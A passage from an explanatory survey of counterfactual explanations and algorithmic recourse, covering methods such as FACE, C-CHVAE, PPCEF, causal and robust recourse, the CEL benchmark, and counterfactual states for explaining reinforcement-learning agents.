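| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

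Pockets were common, but the generators put counterfactuals in them much less often, especially on the housing and reoffending data. The lowest figures come from two small datasets. The generator that looked only for the nearest counterfactual did worst or tied for worst on every row, probably because the other two tended to choose counterfactuals further from the original case.

Logistic regression and the bank's formula each divide the space into two connected regions, with no isolated pockets. Every counterfactual for the loan model is therefore justified, including the one with a debt of minus £3,000. Requiring justification rules out some counterfactuals that result from quirks of the model, but a realistic counterfactual must also lie where data are dense.

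### Staying near past cases

FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, looks for a route through past cases instead of a single jump. It links each case in the training data to its neighbours and gives every link a cost. In their experiments, the cost was

−log(density at the midpoint) × length of the link

Suppose a single link of length 1.5 connects the refused applicant to an approved person across a region with a density of 0.05. Its weight is 1.5 × 2.996 = 4.49. A route of three links, each of length 1 and crossing a region with a density of 0.5, has a total weight of 3 × 0.693 = 2.08. FACE selects the longer route because its total weight is lower, as it passes through applicants much like those in the bank's data.

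A standard algorithm finds the shortest path to any case that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence. The user can require a minimum density at the destination and remove links that describe impossible changes, such as growing younger. A dense group of approved applicants may still be separated from the refused one by a gap in the data, in which case FACE chooses a connected group that is further away.

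FACE's result depends heavily on its settings. On an artificial dataset, it found no counterfactual when the limit on link length was strict, a good one when the limit was looser, and a bad one when it was looser still. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* points out that FACE can return only cases already in the data, which limits the choice. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation whose memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, and therefore kept only a sample of the data. For 100,000 applicants, the table of links would have ten billion entries. Each step on the route is also a different person, so the route does not prove that any one person could follow it.

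Van Looveren and Klaise keep a gradient search like Wachter's but add a pull towards a prototype, a typical case of the desired class. The extra term is

θ ‖E(x′) − prototype‖²

where θ sets the strength of the pull. E is an encoder, the half of an autoencoder that compresses a case into a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the case from them. The prototype is the average compressed version of the nearest few cases in the class. Without an encoder, the method uses a nearby real case as the prototype and measures the distance in the original features.

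Guiding the search towards a prototype makes it faster. Adding the prototype term cut the average time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds on handwritten digits, and from 2.7 to 0.35 seconds on breast cancer data. The prototype term can also replace the term that pushes the model's output towards another class. With a black-box model and a 28 × 28 image, the program then runs the model once per step to check the class, instead of 1,568 times to estimate a gradient.

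The weakness is that the pull also copies features that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the prototype is an approved applicant with an income of 55, a debt of 10 and three years in the job. If the refused applicant moves straight towards the prototype, they reach approval at an income of about 49, a debt of 9.5 and 2.5 years in the job. All three features change, and the extra debt lowers the score. The researchers found the same loss of sparsity, though they considered some of the added changes sensible. In the cancer data, for example, a larger maximum radius for the cell nuclei should usually come with a larger average radius.

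### Searching a model of the data

An autoencoder can supply the search space as well as a target. In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) search the latent space, which is made up of the compressed versions of cases. Their method, C-CHVAE, uses a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that nearby points in the latent space decode to similar, realistic cases.

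C-CHVAE encodes the applicant, samples points in a thin shell around the encoded point, decodes each one into a full application and runs the classifier on it. It tries larger shells until one contains an approval, then returns the closest approved application. If the search leaves the range of the training data, the method reports that no counterfactual fits the data. Features that cannot change keep their values and influence the decoding, so a 22-year-old gets suggestions typical of people that age. The method needs no gradient from the classifier and no hand-made distance between categories such as occupations.

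In an artificial example, the data form three clusters, and the classifier approves any point whose second feature is above 6. For points in the lower-right cluster, Ustun and colleagues' integer program and a nearest-point search both raised only the second feature, which moved the points into a corner with no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals landed inside a cluster.

On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers and more often connected to real cases than those of three other methods, but they required larger changes, measured in population percentiles. An applicant may therefore have to choose between an easy change that few people have made and a harder one that many people have made.

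Realism does not rule out adversarial examples either. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* compares C-CHVAE with an attack that searches a latent space for natural-looking inputs. If both use the same networks and every feature can change, their objectives are identical. The model can therefore wrongly approve an altered application that looks ordinary.

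Later methods give the latent space more structure. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) assigns each class its own clusters in the latent space and draws a straight line from the applicant to each cluster centre of the desired class. Decoding points along a line gives a range of counterfactuals, from close to the applicant to typical of the desired class. Because the centres are fixed, the lines for two nearly identical applicants end at the same points. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains the autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly and penalises outliers, large changes and broken rules, such as gaining a degree without getting older.

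A normalising flow gives a more direct check because it calculates how dense the data are at any point. It uses reversible steps to convert the data into independent variables that each follow a standard normal distribution. The density at a point is the density at its converted point, multiplied by how much the conversion stretches the space around the original point.

Two steps are enough for the bank's approved applicants. The variable u₁ is the number of standard deviations between a person's income and the average, and u₂ compares their years in the job with what is usual at that income, which is 6.3 years at £52,000 and 3.4 years at £40,000. The density is then proportional to exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2).

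| Counterfactual | Distance in MADs | u₁ | u₂ | Relative density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 52, debt 8, 1 year in job | 2.2 | −0.3 | −2.93 | 1 |
| Income 40, debt 8, 4 years in job | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 | 24 |

Both counterfactuals score exactly 0. The second is slightly further from the original application but lies in a region 24 times as dense, so a generator that took density into account would probably choose it. When the data is irregular and has many features, neural networks learn the conversion.

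*Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) builds the generator PPCEF on this principle. PPCEF combines validity, distance and density in a single objective without hard constraints. The paper leaves sparsity and actionability, which are PPCEF's weak points, to future work. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPCEF tends to settle on a single counterfactual and often changes many features.

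Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* adds noise to the applicant's record and then removes it, nudging each step towards both the desired class and the original record. Like DiCE, it represents categories such as "tenant" by weights that can change gradually. It still requires a classifier with gradients.

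CounterFlowNet avoids gradients through the classifier by using a generative flow network, which learns to build objects step by step and is unrelated to a normalising flow. At each step, the network either gives a feature a new value or stops. Training makes the probability of each finished counterfactual proportional to its reward, which is the product of scores for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, each raised to a power that the user chooses. Repeated sampling therefore gives varied suggestions, most of them good, whereas an optimiser would return only the best one.

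The sparsity score is exp(−(n − 1)) for n changed features. At full strength, a second change cuts the reward to 37% of what it would otherwise be. After training, the user can also forbid certain changes, because the program removes those actions from the network's choices. In a test on the Adult data, this worked about as well as retraining the network with the same restrictions.

On five datasets, CounterFlowNet changed 19% to 38% of the numerical features, compared with 94% to 98% for C-CHVAE. It also made the smallest changes to those features on every dataset. But its counterfactuals were more often outliers than those of a version of DiCE that draws on real cases, and on two datasets about 5% of CounterFlowNet's counterfactuals were invalid. The method divides each numerical feature into 64 bins and can suggest only their midpoints. Over an income range of £100,000, the midpoints are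 about £1,560 apart, so the applicant could be given a target somewhat above the £52,000 they need.

### The CEL benchmark

These results are hard to compare because each team chose its own data, models and measures. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) published *CEL*, a library and benchmark that covers 14 methods and 18 datasets under one protocol. Thirteen datasets are for classification and five for regression. On each dataset, every method explains the same two models, one linear and one a neural network, and the data are prepared in the same way. The researchers split each dataset into five parts and repeated the experiment with each part held out for testing.

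The benchmark measures validity, distance, the share of features changed, computing time and plausibility, which is the log density that a normalising flow assigns to the counterfactual. The table shows the main results for methods that explain one case at a time.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Close; under 1 second | Can land where data are sparse |
| CADEX (adapted from adversarial examples) | Closest | Less reliable on mixed data; can land where data are sparse |
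| DiCE | Fewest features changed | Moderate plausibility |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes | Few features changed | Slowest, at 474.4 seconds |
| C-CHVAE | Nearly always valid; plausible; 11.7 seconds | Less close than CADEX |
| PPCEF | Nearly always valid; plausible | Less close than CADEX |
| SACE (adapts past cases) | Close to the data | Far from the original case |

Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every criterion and that the choice should depend on the application. CADEX, which uses adversarial techniques to explain models, produced the closest counterfactuals. A lender that ranked generators by distance alone would choose it, even though it can suggest profiles that few real applicants have.

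The times are averages, and they call for some caution. Van Looveren and Klaise had measured between 0.2 and 4 seconds per counterfactual for their own method, so the 474.4 seconds may reflect the implementation or the number of cases in a run as much as the algorithm. (The benchmark's reference list also credits C-CHVAE to Karimi and colleagues, but the method is Pawelczyk and colleagues' work.)

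The plausibility measure favours PPCEF, which uses the same kind of density model in its search. Two of the benchmark's four authors, Furman and Zięba, also helped develop PPCEF. C-CHVAE's high plausibility score is more persuasive because C-CHVAE searches with a different kind of model.

Density is also an incomplete measure of realism. Typical cases score higher, so a change that would be easy for an applicant with an unusual career can score poorly. Density also doesn't measure whether the model is right about the altered case, which distinguishes a sound counterfactual from an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition.

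The benchmark does not score whether a person could carry out the changes or how diverse the counterfactuals are, although DiCE is designed to produce diverse ones. It leaves fairness and robustness to future work, and user studies are needed to find out whether people value the qualities it measures. It tests no tree ensembles, so it omits the exact solvers for them. It also omits FACE and BayCon.

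### One explanation for many people

CEL also covers global methods, which search for a single change that works for everyone the model rejects. An auditor might use them to see what a model generally requires. Finding such a change is hard because people start at different distances from the decision boundary. Earning £22,000 more is enough for approval if someone's score is at least −1.1, but someone who scores −2 would need another £18,000.

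AReS, which looks for fixed changes of this kind, had a validity of 0.17 on the Adult data, so the changes it recommended failed for about five people in six. GLOBE-CE, which fixes only the direction of the change and lets the amount vary, had perfect or nearly perfect validity. In the loan model, it could recommend that everyone raise their income, with the amount set for each person.

Group-wise methods divide people into groups and find a change for each group. GLANCE matched the high validity of methods that explain one case at a time, but its changes moved people at the edge of a group into sparser regions of the data. T-CREx rarely succeeded, but when it did, it found closer and more plausible changes.

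## From a counterfactual to advice that works

Suppose the refused applicant finds a job that pays £52,000 and applies for the loan again. The move resets their years in the job from one to zero, which takes 0.2 points off the score. The application now scores −0.2, so the bank refuses it. In a new job, the applicant would have needed £56,000.

The counterfactual was valid, because the model approves an income of £52,000 with a debt of £8,000 and one year in the job. But neither changing jobs nor waiting for a pay rise produces that profile. For someone who waits, the target is also too high, because an income of £44,000 would be enough after two more years in the same job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses a new job and a pay rise to show that a model's features often don't match the actions open to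 a person. Wachter and colleagues had suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, but a generator can do this only if it has information about which features change together.

### Searching over actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replaced the search for the nearest altered case with a search for the cheapest action:

min over a:  cost(a)  subject to  f(x(a)) ≥ 0

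Here a is an action, such as taking a job with a certain salary, and x(a) is the applicant's record afterwards, including any side effects. The action is an intervention, which sets some features directly and leaves the others to follow from their causes. Calculating x(a) requires a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable is produced from its causes and random noise. The noise stands for everything about a person that the equations leave out.

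Suppose that people who earn more pay off more of their debt, so that among the bank's applicants

debt = 11 − 0.15 × income + noise

The calculation for a new job then has three steps:

1. Infer the noise. At an income of 30, the equation without noise gives a debt of 6.5. The applicant owes 8, so their noise is 1.5.
2. Intervene. The new job sets income to the new salary and years in the job to 0.
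3. Predict. With the same noise and an income of 50, the debt becomes 11 − 7.5 + 1.5 = 5. The score is 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = 0.

The applicant therefore needs a new job that pays £50,000, instead of the £56,000 they would need if their debt stayed at 8. The first step matters because this applicant owes more than is typical for their income. If the bank treated them as average, it would recommend a salary of about £48,000 and then refuse them.

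In an example from Karimi and colleagues, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The applicant could qualify by raising only their salary to $100,000 or only their balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval. The resulting profile is further from the applicant's current one than a profile with only the balance raised, but reaching it takes about half the effort by the researchers' measure.

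They prove that a person who acts only on the features that a nearest counterfactual changes can be sure of reaching it only if those features do not affect any others. Otherwise, the person would also have to keep the affected features from changing, which might be difficult or impossible.

On the German credit data, one model rated a 32-year-old man as a risky borrower. The nearest counterfactual was for him to wait six years. The intervention that required the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the predicted repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 refused people, the changes suggested by earlier methods required more effort than the best interventions, on average 39% more with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures assume that the equations the researchers fitted to the data are correct.

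The causal approach also distinguishes features that a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. A person can't directly choose a better credit score, but paying off debt may raise it. Some actions add to a feature without replacing its usual causes. For example, someone who borrows from relatives to raise their bank balance can keep saving from their salary. A job change is harder to represent because it alters income and years in the job at once. Karimi and colleagues left such actions to later work.

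Finding the action that takes the least effort always yields a counterfactual as well, the profile that results from the action, but finding the nearest counterfactual does not identify an action that would reach it. Even so, Karimi and colleagues found in their survey of recourse that most methods looked for the nearest counterfactual, which requires no causal model.

The cost of an action is also hard to define. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that it should include the time an action takes to have its effect. He also regards effort as subjective, and presents a tool that lets people alter features themselves and judge which changes they could make.

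### When the causal model is uncertain

The loan example treated the equation for debt as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an action has side effects, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, however much data they collect.

The reason is that different causal models can fit all possible data equally well. Suppose an experimenter assigns some people to new jobs, and debts are then evenly spread between 0 and 10 both among those who move and among those who stay. In one causal model, each person would owe the same amount either way. In another, moving reverses the order of people's debts, so someone who would owe 8 if they stayed would owe 2 if they moved. The two models predict the same results for every experiment, because nobody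 can observe one person both moving and staying.

Two proposed methods give advice that is likely to work. The first uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a range of plausible curves instead of a single one. It recommends an action only if the average predicted chance of approval, minus a safety margin, is at least 50%. The margin grows as the predictions become more uncertain. The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect.

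They tested both on a simulated loan dataset with seven variables, where they knew the true equations. The table shows the results when the lender used a linear logistic regression.

| How the method predicts side effects | People for whom the advice worked | Average cost (scaled by feature ranges) |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| Linear equations fitted to data | 19% | 15.4% |
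| Flexible curves fitted to data | 41% | 15.6% |
| Gaussian process with safety margin | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

The single best-fitting equations produced advice that seemed to require only small changes but usually failed, because the smallest change predicted to work only brings a person to the decision boundary, where a small prediction error is enough for a refusal. Failures were much rarer with other classifiers. When the lender used a random forest, advice from the linear equations worked for 94% of people.

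Both approaches still need a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others. Several graphs often fit the same data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that sets both savings and debt works under both.

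The first algorithm looks for the easiest action that works under every causal graph that fits the data. Sometimes no such action exists, for example when the only feature a person can change is, in one of those graphs, an effect of the feature the model uses rather than a cause of it. Under that graph, changing it wouldn't change the model's decision. The second algorithm accepts actions that work under a chosen share of the graphs. In a constructed case with 20 possible graphs, it found an action for all 100 people when the required share was 60%, but for only 38 when the share was 90%.

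Relaxing the requirement means more people receive advice, but more of that advice can fail. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 people, it raised the number who received advice from 341 to 436, while the number whose advice worked fell from 251 to 184. The number who would have acted on advice that didn't work rose from 90 to 252. Giving some people no recommendation would have been better in this case.

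### What a short explanation leaves out

A counterfactual explanation usually mentions only a few features, and Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions that it relies on to be useful. One is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. But an applicant could raise their income by changing jobs, asking for a pay rise or working longer hours, and each has different side effects. The explanation also omits the features that must stay the same. If the bank mentions only income, the applicant has no reason to suspect that changing jobs to earn more could lead the bank to refuse the loan.

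Another assumption is that the training data show how to compare changes in different features. Scaling each feature's changes by its median absolute deviation (MAD) relies on this, so two lenders with different data could recommend different changes to the same person. The effort a change takes also varies between people, so no single scale suits everyone.

The explanation also treats the loan as if it were the applicant's only concern. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance probably shouldn't stay in their current job just to improve a credit application. A higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so raising it may be worthwhile even if another change would be easier.

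Finally, the explanation relies on the model staying the same while the person acts, and on their chances never falling as they move further in the recommended direction. The model that would have approved an applicant at 66% credit use but not at 55% fails the second condition. Many explanations also assume the decision is only yes or no, but a lender sets an interest rate too. The changes needed to get an expensive loan may differ from those needed to get a cheap one, and the lender could choose to explain whichever loan earns it the most.

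A lender could give more suitable advice if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade their privacy. It could instead offer many counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, but that would gradually reveal the model. For the bank's formula, the three varied options in the DiCE example would be enough to work out the whole decision boundary, because the boundary is a plane and the options are three points on it that do not lie on one line.

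Advice based on a true reason for a refusal can also fail when there are several independent reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested 20 language models on explaining refusals under seven systems of eligibility rules. The models' advice became less reliable as the number of independent reasons grew. Of the counterfactual advice that the study's main measure counted as valid, only 59% to 64% worked as written. The paper recommends generating explanations from the decision rules and testing whether acting on those explanations works.

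### Changing the decision or the outcome

Advice can also lead the model to approve an application without making the applicant a better borrower. One valid counterfactual for the loan was an income of £40,000 and a debt of £2,000. Suppose the applicant already earns £40,000 but owes £8,000, and pays off £6,000 of it by borrowing from a relative. The new loan doesn't appear in the bank's records, so the bank approves the application, but the applicant owes as much as before.

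König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which is a favourable decision, from improvement, which is a favourable change in the real outcome. Actions that bring acceptance without improvement are known as gaming. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid, and the model relies partly on symptoms. Taking cough drops could change the prediction without affecting the infection. A nearest counterfactual may still recommend cough drops. The causal method of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera may do so too, because its causal model covers the features but not the outcome.

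Their method adds the outcome to the causal model and solves

min over a:  cost(a)  subject to  P(good outcome after a | x) ≥ γ

where γ is the required confidence, such as 90%. The search can skip any action that does not affect a cause of the outcome. For the hospital visitor, it could recommend vaccination but not cough drops.

König and colleagues argue that real improvement benefits both the lender and the applicant. A lender that promises to accept people who game its model commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without that promise, people may spend effort on changes that no longer help them once the model is retrained. A real improvement should still help after retraining, provided the model is accurate.

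Hospitals and lenders could instead stop using features that people can game, but these features are often good predictors, so the model would become less accurate. Someone can also improve without the current model's prediction reflecting it. König and colleagues would still recommend the improvement and adapt the model, for example by having it compare the person's records from before and after they acted.

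The approach requires knowing what causes the outcome, which is harder to establish than what the model computes. It also puts the lender's aim ahead of the applicant's immediate wish for a loan. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

### Advice that stops working once people follow it

Advice can also stop working when many people use it to game the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that selects programmers for interviews. Its model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Some tools can fake this activity by posting trivial changes every day. If many rejected applicants used them, activity would no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model would stop favouring active applicants.

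One of their constructed examples shows that advice about a real cause of skill can fail in the same way. Among people with both a degree and GitHub activity, 55% are qualified, and the company accepts any group in which at least half are. It rejects only people with neither, who tend to be less able to work independently. If all of them get a degree and become active on GitHub as a result, only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up 20% of the retraining data, the qualified share of people with both features falls to about 43%. The new model then rejects everyone in this group, including people who had their degrees from the start.

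The degree makes these people more likely to be qualified, but it also makes them look the same as stronger applicants. Their earlier lack of GitHub activity was a sign of a difference that no longer shows in their new record.

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. Either the advice is to change an effect of the outcome, as with fake GitHub activity, or the original decision or advice depended on such an effect, as in the degree example. Ruling out both might mean removing useful features from the model. Under some common conditions, such as linear equations with added noise, avoiding advice to change effects is enough.

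The researchers compared methods in five artificial settings and one based on college data, where the model predicted first-year grades. In the college setting, retraining lowered the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed nearest counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse. The rate did not fall in any setting for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. However, the researchers made effects easier to change than causes, and each setting had only one cause and one effect. The 80% drop therefore shows that such advice can fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

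### When the bank retrains its model

Models also change for reasons unrelated to recourse, such as a recession or corrected records. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of £52,000, still counted as having one year in the job, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model, changing the constant from −2 to −2.3. The application scores −0.3 and the bank refuses it, as the applicant would have needed an income of £58,000.

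Robust recourse tries to prepare for such changes. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), which solves

min over x′, max over δ:  loss(f_(w+δ)(x′), approval) + λ × cost(x, x′)

Here w is the model's weights and δ is a change to them within set limits. The loss is high when the changed model is far from approving x′, and λ sets how much the cost counts. In each round, the program finds the permitted δ that increases the loss most for the current candidate. It then moves the candidate slightly to reduce the combined loss and cost under that changed model. For a complicated model, it uses a linear approximation near the case, so the protection depends partly on how accurate the approximation is.

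If the constant in the loan model can fall by up to 0.3, the applicant needs an income of £58,000 to be sure of approval. If the weight on income can also fall from 0.05 to 0.045, the target rises to about £64,400. That is £12,400 more than the current model requires, and the applicant won't have needed the extra income if the model never changes.

Upadhyay and colleagues proved a limit on the extra cost, which depends on the size of the permitted model changes. They tested ROAR on lending and education data, with models retrained on corrected records or on data from later periods or other places. They report robustness of 67% to 100%, without a large increase in cost. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) uses the same framework. It also compares its algorithms with Robust Bayesian Recourse, which came after ROAR and prepares for changes in the data instead of the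 weights.

### Equally accurate models and who bears the burden

A bank can end up with a different model even if nothing in the world has changed. Several models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose another model is as accurate as the bank's and uses this formula:

score = 0.025 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.30 × years in job − 1.2

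Raising income to 52 gives a score of −0.4, so this model refuses an applicant whom the original would approve. But both models give a score of exactly 0 to someone with an income of 44, a debt of 8 and three years in the job, so either model would approve the applicant who waits two years for a pay rise.

In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) searches for such shared solutions within a limit on the person's effort. The algorithm starts by giving every model the same weight and finds the best change for that mixture. It then puts more weight on the models furthest from approving the result, and repeats. It can combine different types of model, such as neural networks and decision trees, whereas ROAR assumes that the new model is a slightly altered version of the old one. A shared solution may not exist within the effort limit. In Jabbari's experiments, raising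 the limit generally helped, but requiring approval from a more varied set of models could greatly reduce success.

Making advice robust can also burden some groups more than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that advice is safest where approved cases greatly outnumber refused ones in the data. Such areas often reflect how the majority behaves, so people from smaller groups may have to change more to reach them. They tested ROAR and two other robust methods in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. The settings that kept more advice valid generally also produced larger differences in burden between groups. Some methods continued to require more change even after all their advice had become valid.

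Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker share the work. When it updates its model, it can train several good candidates and choose one that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen candidate would approve a person with probability p, the probability that at least one of k candidates does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With three candidates, a probability of 60% rises to about 94%, while a probability of 5% rises only to 14%. People in the middle, who are probably near the decision boundary, gain the most. Ganesh and colleagues consider this desirable because a loan could harm someone who is very unlikely to repay it.

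The formula covers one person at a time, but the bank has to use one model for everyone. In the experiments, the researchers chose the candidate model that kept the most people's advice valid. Choosing from ten candidates increased validity without adding to the unfairness, and choosing from 100 increased validity further. Validity barely improved in settings where almost no advice had remained valid. Sometimes no candidate kept everyone's advice valid, which leaves the bank to decide whose advice to honour. This method also protects people only at that bank, whereas robust advice is more likely to work with other lenders.

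A lender could also treat the counterfactual as a promise, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, and approve anyone who meets the old target regardless of the new model's output. This protects the applicant without demanding extra effort, but the lender bears the risk that the old target was wrong. The risk is smaller if the advice improved the applicant's ability to repay.

### Models trained to mislead

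These proposals assume that the lender wants its advice to work. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a model's owner can train it so that counterfactual searches give misleading results. An auditor may find that two groups need similar effort to get approved. But the owner knows a small change to the input that makes the search find a much easier counterfactual, and could use it to offer favoured applicants an easy route to approval while the model appears fair.

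The trick exploits searches that can get stuck in a local minimum. An exact search would expose it, because if an easy route starts from a point right next to the applicant, a route of almost the same length must start from the applicant too, and the search would find it. But an auditor who can only submit test applications cannot run an exact search and might still miss the easier route.

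## Explaining an agent by a state in which it would act differently

Unlike a loan decision, an agent's decision is one step in a long sequence. Suppose a taxi agent drives north while its passenger waits to the south. An observer might ask in what similar situation the taxi would have gone south. The answer is a counterfactual state. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a state s′ that differs as little as possible from the observed state s, but in which the agent's policy chooses action a′ instead of a.

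In a small game, a program can find the nearest counterfactual state exactly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state of a simple taxi game by the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Moving the taxi one square counts as a distance of 1, and so does any change to the passenger's location or the destination. The program runs the policy on every state at a distance of 1 from the one being explained, then continues outwards from those in which the action stays the same. All states closer than the nearest counterfactual have the original action, so the search always reaches it.

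In one state, the taxi stood on the passenger's square and a trained agent picked the passenger up. Moving the taxi by one square, or the passenger to another stop, changed the action to driving. The program also maps the connected region in which the action stays the same. For the pickup, this region had only three states, which differed only in the destination. A good agent should act this way, because the destination does not affect whether the passenger can get in. In another state, a half-trained agent drove away from the passenger, and any single change to the state altered its action. The fully trained agent drove towards the passenger and took the same action throughout a region of 125 states. A small region therefore suggests a problem only when the action should suit many situations.

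This search visits states one by one, so it is slow when the region is large, and its results are hard to interpret if the features are raw pixels. It also does not check whether the game can reach the counterfactual state from the observed one.

### Why methods for classifiers fall short

A policy maps features to one output, as a classifier does, so many counterfactual generators for classifiers can also run on policies. Gajcin and Dusparic explain why the results may still be poor explanations. They used FACE, which looks for routes through past cases, to find a chess position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. This position looked much like the current one, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. Two states can also look very different but be only a few actions apart.

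Randomness in the environment is another difficulty. A taxi agent may need ten steps to reach the counterfactual state, and by then the traffic may have changed so that the agent no longer takes the desired action.

An agent's action may also serve a longer plan. Suppose a taxi with a passenger on board takes a detour to pick up someone else. The most useful explanation is that it would have taken the direct route if its current goal had been to deliver the first passenger. A counterfactual that changed only the taxi's position or the traffic would not express this. Gajcin and Dusparic list five kinds of cause that an explanation could vary: the features of the state, the agent's goal, its priorities among several objectives, outside events, and social expectations. Each could explain a single action, a plan or a whole policy. That makes 15 combinations, and the generators they reviewed covered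 only one, in which changed features lead to a different action.

Reinforcement learning has no ready-made training data for a generator. Researchers can collect states by running the agent, but they then get only the states that arise under its own policy.

Agents are in one respect easier to explain than loan decisions, because a game or simulator already contains the rules by which one state leads to another. Advice on a loan requires someone to estimate a causal model.

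### Altering the agent's internal representation

Olson and colleagues wanted to explain agents that play Atari games from screen images. Their system generates a complete new image for each explanation.

The agent's neural network turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, z, and its last layer turns z into a probability for each action. The researchers trained three further parts:

1. An encoder compresses the image into 16 numbers. Another network, the discriminator, tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and training adjusts the encoder to make this impossible. The 16 numbers then describe the scene without the details that determine the action.
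2. A generator network redraws the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to get the missing details from the probabilities, so different probabilities produce a different image.
3. A Wasserstein autoencoder compresses z into a space in which nearby points correspond to realistic values of z.

The third part is necessary because simply setting the probability of the desired action to 100% could produce unrealistic images. Instead, the program starts from the compressed version of the agent's own z, written w₀, and uses gradient descent to minimise

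‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | w))

where p(a′ | w) is the probability that the agent would choose a′ if its internal numbers were those that w stands for. Like Wachter's objective, this combines a distance with a term that favours the desired output. The agent's last layer turns the result into new action probabilities, and the generator draws the image from them.

For Q*bert, a game in which a character hops onto cubes to change their colour, one image showed that the agent would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the cube up and to the right. Other images were less successful. One from a submarine game contained two submarines, which never appeared together in the training data, and small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared.

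To test how real the images looked, the researchers asked 30 people without machine learning expertise to play Space Invaders for five minutes and then rate 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real game images averaged 4.97, the counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the system 1.93. They also tried an existing method for classifiers as a comparison, but left it out of the study because it returned either the original image or one covered in speckles.

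### Spotting a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues then tested whether counterfactual states could help people find a fault. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship masked out of the images. The two agents scored about the same, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

Sixty people who were not machine learning experts watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent they thought was faulty and whether it could not see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they looked at ten explanations for each agent and noted which objects it seemed to pay attention to. Each explanation showed the original image, an image in which the agent would act differently, and highlights marking the differences. After seeing a summary of their notes, they answered the original questions again.

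Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states, and the other half saw real images. The real images came from a set of 25 million recorded ones, and each was the nearest image in which the agent took a different action.

| Explanations | Chose the faulty agent before | Chose the faulty agent after | Also named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
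| Nearest recorded images | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Guessing would identify both the agent and the fault 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but the recorded images clearly did not help much. Even among 25 million images, the nearest one often differed from the original in many ways. Sometimes the ship had moved, which hid the fault. In the generated images for the faulty agent, the ship never moved.

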